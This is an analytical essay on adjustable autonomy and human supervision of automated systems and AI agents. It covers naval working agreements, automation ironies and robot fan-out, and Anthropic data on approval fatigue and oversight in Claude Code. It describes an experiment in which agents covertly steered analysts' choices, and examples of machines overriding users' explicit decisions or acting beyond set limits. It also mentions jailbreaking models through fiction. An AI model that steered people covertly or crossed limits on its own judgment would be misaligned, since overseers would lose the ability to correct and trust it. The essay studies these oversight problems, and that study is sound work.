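A doctrine statement covers what the ship may do in combat. Researchers have proposed extending this idea to the rest of an operator's work through working agreements, in which the operator states beforehand what automation may do and when it needs approval. Henryk Arciszewski, Tjerk de Greef and Jan van Delft published an early version in 2009, developed in the Netherlands for naval command centers. Its five settings range from manual work through advice, consent and veto to full automation, and an operator can apply them to particular tasks and types of object.

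Suppose an operator has to identify the vessels in a busy shipping lane. The agreement might look like this:

| Kind of vessel | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Ferry on its published route | Label it without asking |
| Fishing boat in its usual waters | Label it unless the operator objects |
| Vessel that sends no identification signal | Propose a label and wait for consent |
| Vessel in distress | Leave it to the operator |

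When the lane gets busier, the operator might also let the software label fishing boats without asking. The other rows stay the same, and the operator still knows which vessels need attention. The agreement can state what happens if the operator doesn't answer, so the operator decides this in advance, whereas Kaa had to decide it for the mine-clearing robot.

In 2010 de Greef, Arciszewski and Mark Neerincx reported a test of the adaptive system with Dutch navy personnel in a simulated command center. Performance and workload improved compared with a fixed division of work. This is encouraging because the participants knew the real job, but the study tested the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how much the agreements contributed. It also doesn't show how people would manage when a situation fitted none of the rows.

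In 2017, Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues, who worked on the US Navy's side of such research, described working agreements as a reusable design for control stations like IMPACT. They wanted the agreement to stay visible on the screen so that the operator could check and change the division of work during a mission. This would address part of what went wrong with the F/A-18, because the battery's officers could have seen that readying the launchers would lead to a launch. Nobody appears to have tested whether a crew with a minute to decide would check the agreement.

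Personality influenced the settings people chose in the 2012 drone experiment, so if every operator wrote their own working agreement, how cautiously a ship acted could depend on who was on watch. Navies avoid this problem with doctrine statements by requiring the captain to approve them. A captain could likewise set limits for each working agreement and let operators adjust it within them.

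## Whether people can still supervise what they have delegated

A captain who sets limits for an operator's working agreement keeps formal authority, the right to overrule both the operator and the software. Effective authority is the ability to use that right, which means noticing that something is wrong, understanding it and acting in time. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made a similar distinction within companies in 1997, between the right to decide and actual control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a veto but very little effective authority, because it had only about a minute to use it.

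Effective authority fails if any one part of it fails:

chance of stopping a mistake = chance of noticing it × chance of then understanding it × chance of then acting in time

Suppose a supervisor must complete three steps in turn to stop a mistake, with invented chances of success of 90, 80 and 70 percent. The supervisor would then stop about half of the mistakes. A perfect stop button would raise only the last chance, to 100 percent, and 28 percent of the mistakes would still get through.

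### How delegation wears the ability down

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 article about process plants and aircraft, that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, yet leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. People are then left mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and the automation makes them worse at both tasks.

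Operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skill, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. But they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal running. If they have only been watching, they also have to build a picture of what the process has been doing, which they would already have after an hour of controlling it by hand.

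Watching an automated system is difficult too. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. If the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't properly check those decisions, only judge whether they look acceptable. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, leaving the operator with a plant that is almost out of control.

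Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors won't have.

Later experiments support parts of her argument, which her article did not test. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Participants who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control beforehand lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely came from receiving answers passively instead of working them out.

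People can also lose track of what automation is doing when it has several modes. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus flew into a mountainside near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One of the most likely explanations was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet a minute, which is about four times as fast. As in the Asiana crash, the pilots had given the command themselves.

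Adjustable autonomy increases the number of modes a machine can be in. A machine with five permissions that someone can switch on or off has 2⁵, or 32, possible configurations, and the supervisor has to know which one is active to predict what the machine will do. This difficulty comes with the fine-grained control that Bradshaw's sets of actions make possible. It is also consistent with the Air Force drone experiment in which mixed levels of automation left some participants with false beliefs about the current setting.

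### Better routine work, worse failures

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each experiment by its degree, which rises when software takes on later functions (deciding as well as analyzing, for example) or does more within one function.

As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved as long as the automation worked. Workload also fell, though the pattern was weaker. People with higher degrees of automation performed worse when it failed and were less aware of the situation. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

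The losses were most likely to appear when automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action, as they did in Rovira's battle simulation. This happens before formal authority passes to the machine. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer chooses each action, but the person must still approve it. People's effective authority may therefore shrink even while the rules require their consent for every action.

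The meta-analysis compared results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effects more reliably than their size. Most of the evidence also came from simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction. Professional crews with good procedures may well avoid some of the losses, but that is little help to people who supervise software without training.

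### How many machines one person can manage

A supervisor with several machines has less attention for each. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can manage. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

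fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 stands for the robot that the operator is currently helping. If each robot works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. The operator helps robot A from minute 0 to minute 3, then B, C, D and E in turn, and finishes with E at minute 15, when A needs help again.

The formula assumes this perfect rota. Real robots get stuck at irregular times, so sometimes two need help at once and sometimes none does. The next table compares the rota with a standard queueing calculation in which the robots need help independently of one another and both times vary randomly (with exponential distributions) around the same averages.

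| Average at any moment | Perfect rota | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Robots working | 4 | 3.2 |
| Robots receiving help | 1 | 0.8 |
| Robots waiting for help | 0 | 1.0 |
| Share of time the operator is busy | 100% | 80% |

On average, one robot is now waiting at any given time, and a robot that asks for help waits 3.7 minutes, although the operator has nothing to do for a fifth of the shift. Assuming that requests are independent is still fairly optimistic, because a storm or a faulty map can stop all five robots together, and then the last one waits 12 minutes. That delay is a nuisance for a robot parked in a warehouse, but a drone may not have enough fuel to wait.

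Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the calculation in a 2008 study of drone operators. They counted time in the queue, time for the operator to reorient, and time when a drone needed help but the operator hadn't noticed. In a version of the formula that Cummings and her colleagues use, waiting time is added to interaction time in the denominator, so 3 minutes of waiting would cut the fan-out in the example from 5 to 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3. In their simulation, including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67 percent, and most of the delay came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed help. Even when the drones did nearly everything and the operator only handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 percent.

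More autonomy raises neglect time, but fan-out may not rise if the operator also needs longer to catch up. If the robot works for 24 minutes and the operator then needs 6 minutes to find out what it has been doing, fan-out is still 5. This is Bainbridge's problem again, because every interaction now includes the time the operator needs to rebuild a picture of the situation.

Software agents run into the same limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic report in which agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions that staff used to set up, direct and supervise AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. An idle agent costs almost nothing, unlike an idle drone, so people have little reason not to start more agents than they can follow. According to Inc.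 Russia, even a non-technical employee would need half the working day, by the same report's estimate, to read everything their agents produce.

### Approving one action at a time

The most obvious way to keep authority over an agent is to make it ask before every action, but users' attention fades, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of permission requests, compared with 93 percent in the company's earlier count.

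A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded each tester's response.

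Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people working on real projects may be more careful. But that was true throughout the test, so it doesn't explain why the testers caught fewer commands as the number of requests grew. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and small-team plans. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, accepts that people stop checking. Willison (2026) is more doubtful about how well auto mode resists attacks, and wants independent confirmation.

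Many users no longer review every step. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have run Claude Code with the checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. One reason is probably that a plan describes what the user wants in terms the user understands, while a single command may be a line of code halfway through a long job. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when it is easy to change. But the two rates don't measure the same thing. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in it.

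### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience with it. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

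| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may only be people finding the setting they already wanted.

The agent also stops by itself to ask for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and another 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, as the tests of language-model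 agents described earlier also found.

These stops are useful to a supervisor because they work even when the supervisor hasn't noticed anything. But the agent has to recognize its own uncertainty, so they offer little protection when it is confidently wrong.

### Better-aimed supervision or less of it

Anthropic interprets the numbers as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. On this reading, supervision has become better targeted. The approval experiment partly supports this, because approving commands one at a time caught few of the dangerous ones. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

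The other reading is that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports in a heading that experienced users give agents more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". Interruptions rose by four percentage points, while sessions with no manual approval rose by about 20.

Interruptions per turn also overstate the amount of checking if the turns contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one prompt from a novice sets off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. If these novices and experts interrupted as often as the new and experienced users in the earlier study, the rates per action would be:

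Novices: 5 interruptions in 100 turns × 5 actions = 1 per 100 actions

Experts: 9 interruptions in 100 turns × 12 actions = 0.75 per 100 actions

This comparison is rough because the second study rated how well people understood the task, and someone who has used Claude Code for 750 sessions can still be a novice at a particular job. It still shows that people can intervene more often per turn but less often relative to the amount of work done.

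Not all interruptions are corrections. In 32 percent of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Data from Anthropic's public interface for developers, which cover many companies' agents, support the less reassuring reading. People had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. The drop doesn't prove carelessness, because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, but it means people are least involved where mistakes are hardest to see. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and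 sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

These numbers don't settle the question, because they measure what users do and not the mistakes they miss. Settling it would take an experiment like the one on approvals, with a dangerous action planted in the middle of a long automatic run, to see how many experienced users interrupt in time. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to believe that users lose little safety when they stop approving each action, but not yet that monitoring has replaced those approvals. Programmers are also a favorable case, because they can test an agent's code and restore an old version. Anthropic expects supervision to change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

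### Whose judgment goes into the plan

If people are poor at checking single steps, they could keep authority over plans instead, and they appear to be doing so already. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic attributed about 70 percent of planning decisions to the user and about 80 percent of execution decisions to Claude. A supervisor who sets the goal and rejects two plans in five seems to have kept the most important part of the work.

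An experiment by the Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin shows how much of this supervision can be a formality. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess an imaginary advice program for farms. The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. Without telling them, the researchers had randomly assigned each agent to favor one option in each choice. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data and give way if the evidence went against it.

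The analysts picked the agent's option in 86 percent of the choices, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. When analysts had first stated a preference, they changed it 60 percent of the time if the agent disagreed and 6 percent if it agreed. Afterwards, 77 percent used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 percent said where the arguments came from. Fifty-two percent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

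A study of who decides would count every one of those decisions as the analyst's. The agent's influence weakened later in the task. When the agent favored extending the program to all the farms, 54 percent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favored something else. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to the numerical threshold that the recommendation had to meet. Following the agent also did no obvious harm, because both options were defensible. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered a single task and used assistants that the researchers had deliberately set up to take a side.

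An ordinary agent may have no such fixed preference, but it still has to propose something. The analysts who followed the agent most closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. People in that position have no reason to ask for more control, so if a system waits for its supervisor to lower its autonomy, that may never happen.

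## Whether adjustable autonomy is a middle path: the arguments

The case for adjustable autonomy as a middle path between tool and teammate is that a system can act with initiative inside limits that people set, and that people can take back control. *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes how KAoS should achieve this. People set an agent's permissions and duties according to how competent they think it is in a given situation, and change them as it works. But being able to take back control does little for a supervisor who never sees a reason to do so.

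The claim combines four conditions:

- The system decides some things that nobody has decided for it.
- People determine what it may and must do.
- They can change those limits while it is in use.
- A tighter limit takes effect whether or not the system would have chosen it.

The owner of a washing machine chooses almost everything it does, and nobody can deactivate a land mine remotely once it is buried. The Mars rover Perseverance meets all four conditions. It picks its own path between waypoints, and planners on Earth can forbid areas or tighten its safety rules, although a change reaches the rover only at the next radio contact.

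### Dividing the work and helping each other

All four conditions are about authority, which is only part of joint work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, group adjustable autonomy with other approaches that look for a "sweet spot" between remote control and full independence. Their objection to these approaches has the following structure:

- Adjusting autonomy changes who does a task or who has authority over it.
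- Joint work also depends on how the parties support each other while they do it.
- No division of tasks and authority provides that support.
- So a machine can be a poor partner at every setting.

Joint work depends on mutual support. A pianist may play the same notes alone and in a duet, but in the duet has to listen and adjust to the other player. Some support is useful but optional, and Johnson and colleagues call this a soft dependency. For example, a delivery robot can finish its round without telling the kitchen that it is running late, but the kitchen could plan better if it did.

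They also ran a pilot experiment in which twelve people, working in teams of two to eight, collected colored blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. Each person could see only the room they were in. About 60 percent of the communication was progress reports and messages about where the blocks were. When the order became more complicated, progress reports became the most common kind of message. The researchers drew no firm conclusions. No machines took part, so the pilot illustrates how people coordinate but doesn't show whether machines would be more useful if they did the same.

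The premise about what an adjustment changes fits a single dial better than it fits KAoS. Johnson and colleagues' 2011 article gives the example of software that lists options and selects one only when a person asks. If the designers let it select without being asked, its level of autonomy goes up, but the person can no longer see the options or start the selection. The level doesn't reflect either loss. Someone adjusting policies, however, can add an obligation to show the options. Bradshaw and colleagues, some of whom also worked on coactive design, propose using policies in this way, to put a team's agreements and conventions into a form that agents can follow. The premise that no division of authority provides support is therefore too strong if authority includes the power to impose duties.

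Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, give a fuller list of what support requires. They start from the "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together, keep each other informed and repair misunderstandings. Drivers on a highway, for example, have such an agreement about the rules of the road, and someone rushing a passenger to a hospital may turn on the hazard lights to signal that they are temporarily leaving the agreement. The table compares each challenge with what an adjuster can provide by changing permissions and obligations.

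| Challenge for the machine | What an adjuster can provide |
|---|---|
| Enter into a Basic Compact, and signal if it is unable or unwilling to continue | A duty to report failure, but not a commitment to the goal |
| Model what the others intend and whether they are in trouble | Nothing |
| Be predictable, and predict the others | Limits that narrow what it may do |
| Accept direction | New permissions, bans and duties at any time |
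| Make its status and intentions obvious | A duty to report them |
| Interpret the others' signals | Nothing |
| Negotiate goals | Very little, because people set the goals |
| Plan step by step, with every plan open to revision | A duty to consult before changing a plan |
| Direct attention to what matters without swamping people | Rules about when to report |
| Keep the effort of coordinating low | Fewer requests for approval, but more settings to manage |

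Adjustable autonomy fully meets only the demand that a machine accept direction, which is also the demand for which Klein and colleagues recommend policies. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the list to two needs. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. An adjuster can directly let people redirect the machine, but can only require the machine to show them what it is doing and will do next.

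A requirement doesn't help if the machine can't fulfill it. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, automation may compensate until it reaches its limit, and the crew then takes over too late. A rule could require the automation to warn the crew earlier, but Klein and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold usually triggers the warning too early or too late, and the machine would need some judgment to choose the right moment.

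The objection refutes the view that adjustable autonomy makes a machine a teammate. It also weakens the more modest middle-path claim, because people who can't see what a machine is doing don't know when to withdraw its freedom. The problem is smallest where there is little joint work, as with a probe flying past Neptune, and greatest where joint work is continuous, as when analysts and software agents try to make sense of a cyberattack together. Bradshaw and colleagues argue in their article on the seven myths that it no longer makes sense to speak of handing over a task in such cases.

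### Who chooses the setting

Even if a machine kept everyone perfectly informed, one could still make the relocation argument that adjustability only moves the choice between tool and teammate elsewhere.

- Someone or something must choose the machine's level of autonomy.
- If a person chooses it, the machine is a tool with settings.
- If the machine chooses it, the machine has a teammate's discretion.
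- If a rule determines it, authority lies with the rule's author, who made the decision earlier and perhaps elsewhere.
- So there is no middle path, and the original choice comes back at the point where someone sets the level.

It is hard to deny that someone must choose a machine's level of autonomy. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats changing an authorization rule as another action that someone must have the authority to take. Bradshaw and colleagues add that only people answer for the consequences and decide how much authority to delegate to machines. On that view, a machine can set its own level of autonomy only if a person has given it that power.

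But a person and a machine can share the choice, as Miller's seven degrees of authority allow. Two questions help establish who controls the setting: whose choice stands if the person and the software disagree, and what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If they disagree | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The software proposes a change, and the person must approve it | The person's choice stands | The setting stays the same |
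| The software makes the change, and the person can reverse it | The person's choice stands | The software's choice stands |
| The software makes the change, and the person can't reverse it | The software's choice stands | The software's choice stands |

The two tests give different answers when the person can reverse a change but doesn't have to approve it. Neither the person nor the machine is clearly the one choosing in that case, so the argument's list of choosers is too simple. In practice, though, the result often depends on what happens when the person does nothing, because supervisors miss much of what they could reverse.

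A machine whose level of autonomy a person chooses may or may not be a tool, depending on what "tool" means. Suppose a shop owner gives a new buyer a budget of $5,000 a month. The owner has chosen the limit, but the buyer still decides what to stock. The same is true if the buyer is a program. The program is a tool if a tool is anything whose purpose and limits a person sets, but not if a tool is something that makes no choices of its own. The premise that the machine is a tool is true in the first sense, but the argument against a middle path works only in the second, because those who defend a middle path already accept that people set the limits.

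The usual reply to the premise about a machine that chooses its own level is that its discretion can be bounded, revocable and different for each task. Friday, the office assistant in Electric Elves, had discretion of this kind over when to ask its user. Each part of the reply depends on a further condition:

- A bound is only as good as its enforcement. A faulty Friday could have ignored its limits, because nothing outside it enforced them.
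- Revoking a permission affects only what happens next, and it has to happen in time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilize a market before any trader could react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless.
- Setting discretion task by task keeps an assistant that may reschedule lunch from cancelling a board meeting. It also gives people more settings to keep track of.

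Where these conditions hold, the machine's discretion is clearly narrower than an equal partner's. But a bank clerk's discretion is also bounded, revocable and different for each task, and we wouldn't call the clerk a tool. So the reply shows that a machine with this kind of discretion need not be an equal, but it leaves open whether the machine resembles a subordinate.

The premise about rules is mostly right. The captain who approves a doctrine statement on an Aegis ship, and the designers who put a value on a collision in Kaa, make decisions that take effect later, perhaps while they are asleep. The person who writes a rule may be the person it affects. Friday's users wrote the rule that protected their own lunch hours, so they made the decision earlier but kept the authority themselves. Deciding earlier can improve a decision, since a captain may have days to consider a rule but only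 a minute to consider a radar contact. But the captain then has less information, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the contact will look like.

The person who chooses a setting doesn't always have the most influence over it. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other can't independently find out what the options are. If software tells an operator that the workload is rising and offers two settings, the operator chooses between them, but the software has already excluded the others. Zheng, Pan and Lan call an approval substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and actually overrule the recommendation.

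The relocation argument therefore shows that people still have to decide who is in charge, even when a system is adjustable. It doesn't show that they face the same choice between tool and teammate at each place the decision moves to. Whether software may label fishing boats without asking is a much smaller question, and people can answer it without deciding what kind of thing the software is.

### One line or two dimensions

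Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues against the single line from tool to teammate that the phrase "middle path" suggests. He argues that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation led designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can be high on both, as in his example of a pump that gives pain medicine to hospital patients.

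| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. A lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total prevent an overdose. | The patient squeezes a trigger. Software uses sensors and medical data to choose a safe dose, and the patient can find out why there are limits. |
| Low human control | A drip gives a fixed amount at regular times. | The machine chooses doses that vary with the time of day, the patient's activity and sensor readings. |

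Shneiderman usually prefers the high-high design, but he makes exceptions for airbags, which have to work without anyone's consent, and for activities like cycling and playing the piano, which people enjoy doing themselves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and treats too much automation and too much human control as separate dangers. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice. Its designers left MCAS out of the user manual, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual control. This matters for the middle-path claim because the pilots could not withdraw the software's autonomy when nobody had told them they had that power.

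Adjustable autonomy is a rival to Shneiderman's framework if it means a single scale on which more automation always means less human control. It is an instance of the framework if people can keep automation high and still set, change and withdraw its limits. *Human-controllable AI* supports the second reading, since it describes the design with high automation and high human control as a system that operates within clearly defined human boundaries.

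Another of Shneiderman's examples, the phone camera, suggests that the one-dimensional scale and the two-dimensional framework can both be right. The photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it, while the camera sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands. Control and automation are both high because they mostly apply to different decisions. For a single decision, such as where to focus, the one-dimensional scale still holds, because either the camera or the photographer chooses the point. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can touch the person's face on the screen. This is a small act of adjustable autonomy, because the photographer takes back one decision and leaves the others to the camera. Sheridan and Verplank also intended their scale for a single step. So the two-dimensional framework describes a whole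 product, and adjustable autonomy is one way for a product to combine high control with high automation.

Shneiderman concedes that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, two people can place the same product at different points on his two axes, and his claim that high-high designs are more likely to be reliable and safe rests on examples, not measurements. It is also unclear whose control is high in the pump example. The patient asks for medicine, the software chooses the dose, and in his design a hospital center monitors hundreds of pumps. Human control may be high in total while the patient has little of it, so adding a second axis doesn't answer the relocation argument.

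In their article on the myths, Bradshaw and colleagues use a different pair of axes, self-sufficiency (the machine's competence) and self-directedness (its freedom). Giving a machine more freedom than its competence justifies invites over-trust, and giving it less than it could handle leads people to under-use it. They advise designers to raise freedom and competence together. This gives whoever adjusts the machine a target, which Shneiderman's framework does not. But when both are high, even a well-balanced machine can cause trouble because the people around it may not understand what it is doing.

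### A subordinate is neither a tool nor an equal

A subordinate is a familiar example of something between a tool and an equal. Miller points out that delegation is hierarchical. The supervisor has authority over some goals and resources and hands over part of it. His example is an anesthesiologist who supervises several subordinates at once, reviewing each plan at the start and hearing periodic updates. Only a significant departure from the plan justifies an interruption. A supervisor could run a group of software agents in much the same way.

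The comparison with subordinates supports the middle path because it shows that initiative and obedience can go together. An experienced nurse makes many decisions that no doctor ordered, but still works within a doctor's instructions. The comparison also explains why the argument over tools and teammates is so hard to settle. Each side can point to a true feature of subordinates, who follow instructions as tools do and use judgment as teammates do.

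But the relationship between a supervisor and a human subordinate depends on the subordinate's ability to understand the purpose of the work, accept blame and resign. Machines lack these abilities or have them only in part. Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that machines might at best one day be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be. In their paper on policies, Bradshaw and colleagues similarly compared machines to a five-year-old helping with the dishes. The child doesn't necessarily save the adult any effort, because the adult's work changes from washing dishes to watching the child.

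The forecast looks too pessimistic about language. Language-model agents now discuss goals, explain their plans and answer follow-up questions. Part of what a Basic Compact requires is therefore within reach, but an agent can converse fluently without being committed to what it says. An agent that writes "I'll let you know if anything changes" may have no mechanism that makes it do so. If it breaks the promise, the supervisor can't hold it responsible as they could a human subordinate, and can only tighten its limits or complain to its maker.

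A subordinate is therefore a good model for how to divide authority, but a poor one for how to divide responsibility.

### A rover that halts against its command

If a ground team orders a rover to drive 100 meters and it stops after 60, it has disobeyed the most recent order and may seem to have put its own judgment above its supervisors'. Perseverance stopped short in a similar way in late 2024, when its safety rules halted two drives because it could not measure its own movement.

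In that case the rover was following one instruction from its operators over another. People had decided beforehand that the safety rule would override the order to drive. They could also change that decision, and did so for the third drive by loosening the rule. Such a halt meets every condition of the middle-path claim.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses the term "perceived disobedience" for a factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor. Many machines that nobody thinks of as teammates also block commands. Shneiderman, who rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners", recommends interlocks, devices that prevent dangerous actions. For example, interlocks keep a self-cleaning oven shut above 600 degrees Fahrenheit and stop pilots from reversing the engines' thrust until a sensor indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

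Interlocks can be wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed in heavy rain in Warsaw with more weight on one main landing gear than on the other. For about nine seconds its interlocks blocked the thrust reversers and the spoilers, which help the brakes by pressing the aircraft onto the runway. The aircraft ran off the end, and two people died. The crew's high speed and a change in the wind contributed, but the pilots had no way to override the rule in time. Halting works well for a rover, which can usually wait safely for new instructions, but not for an aircraft on a wet runway.

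### An agent that may refuse

Refusal is harder to fit into the middle path when the machine has to judge whether an order is a bad one. Mirsky argues that AI systems should sometimes do this, as a guide dog does when its handler says "forward" and a car is coming. Earlier work by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz gave robots a procedure for rejecting a command and explaining why. Mirsky wants machines to consider the plan behind the command as well. Suppose a blind person is walking to a pharmacy with a guide robot and tells it to turn left. The robot would work through five steps:

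1. It keeps in view its standing goal, which is the handler's safety.
2. It identifies the handler's present goal, which is to reach the pharmacy.
3. It infers the handler's plan, which is to follow the street on the left and use the crossing at the end.
4. It checks the plan against both goals. The turn is safe, but the handler can't safely use the crossing.
5. It suggests another street before they turn. If they reach the crossing anyway, it may refuse to go forward.

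An oven's lock tests one condition that an engineer specified. The robot has to predict where an instruction will lead, so it can misread the handler's plan or overestimate the danger. It has real discretion, but only over whether to help with a particular step.

Some of the machines in Mirsky's examples do much more than decline a request. A grammar checker changes a legal document after the user has dismissed its suggestion. A warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. A machine that refuses to cross a road leaves a requested action undone, while these machines perform actions that people have not permitted. The middle-path claim can accommodate the first kind of disobedience if people have granted the right to decline and can take it back. It can't accommodate the second kind, because a machine that may cross a limit on its own judgment isn't bound by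 that limit.

Mirsky's levels don't separate the two. The grammar checker is at level 1, where the machine supposedly only supports the user, yet it overrules an explicit decision. The guide dog that won't cross the road is at level 2.

Even a machine that only declines orders shifts authority. Mirsky acknowledges that developers program the machine's disobedience but argues that it is still disobedience from the user's point of view. She also wants human designers to keep ultimate control of the machine. The user therefore loses the final say to people who are not present, as the relocation argument predicts. How much that matters depends on whether the user has another way to act. A handler can let go of a robot and cross the road alone, and a patient who has reached the pump's limit can call a nurse. Someone who depends on a single machine and has nobody else to ask has in effect lost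 the decision.

Designers can reduce the loss by having the machine ask for confirmation instead of refusing outright. In Miller's version, a subordinate warns that it may not survive the task and then asks, "Are you sure you want it?" If the person can insist, they still make the final decision, although they may insist out of impatience. If they can't, the refusal protects them from that mistake but also blocks them when the machine is wrong.

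In either case the agent has to announce its refusal. Klein and colleagues require a team member to signal when it is "unable or unwilling" to take part fully. If a machine stops working without saying so, people keep relying on work it isn't doing. Attackers could also exploit a right to refuse by inventing a good reason for the agent to disobey. Mirsky notes that people already get around the safeguards of language models by presenting harmful requests as fiction, so she proposes a second layer of protection for the refusal mechanism itself.

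An agent that may refuse other orders still seems to need to obey an order to stop. If it could refuse, people could no longer withdraw its freedom, and the middle-path claim would fail. But if a robot's handler says "stop" in the middle of the road while a car is approaching, a robot that obeys at once puts the handler in danger. The robot's designers could have it treat the order as an instruction to go to the nearest safe place and stop there, but they would have to decide how far it may go first and who can tell it that it has gone too far.
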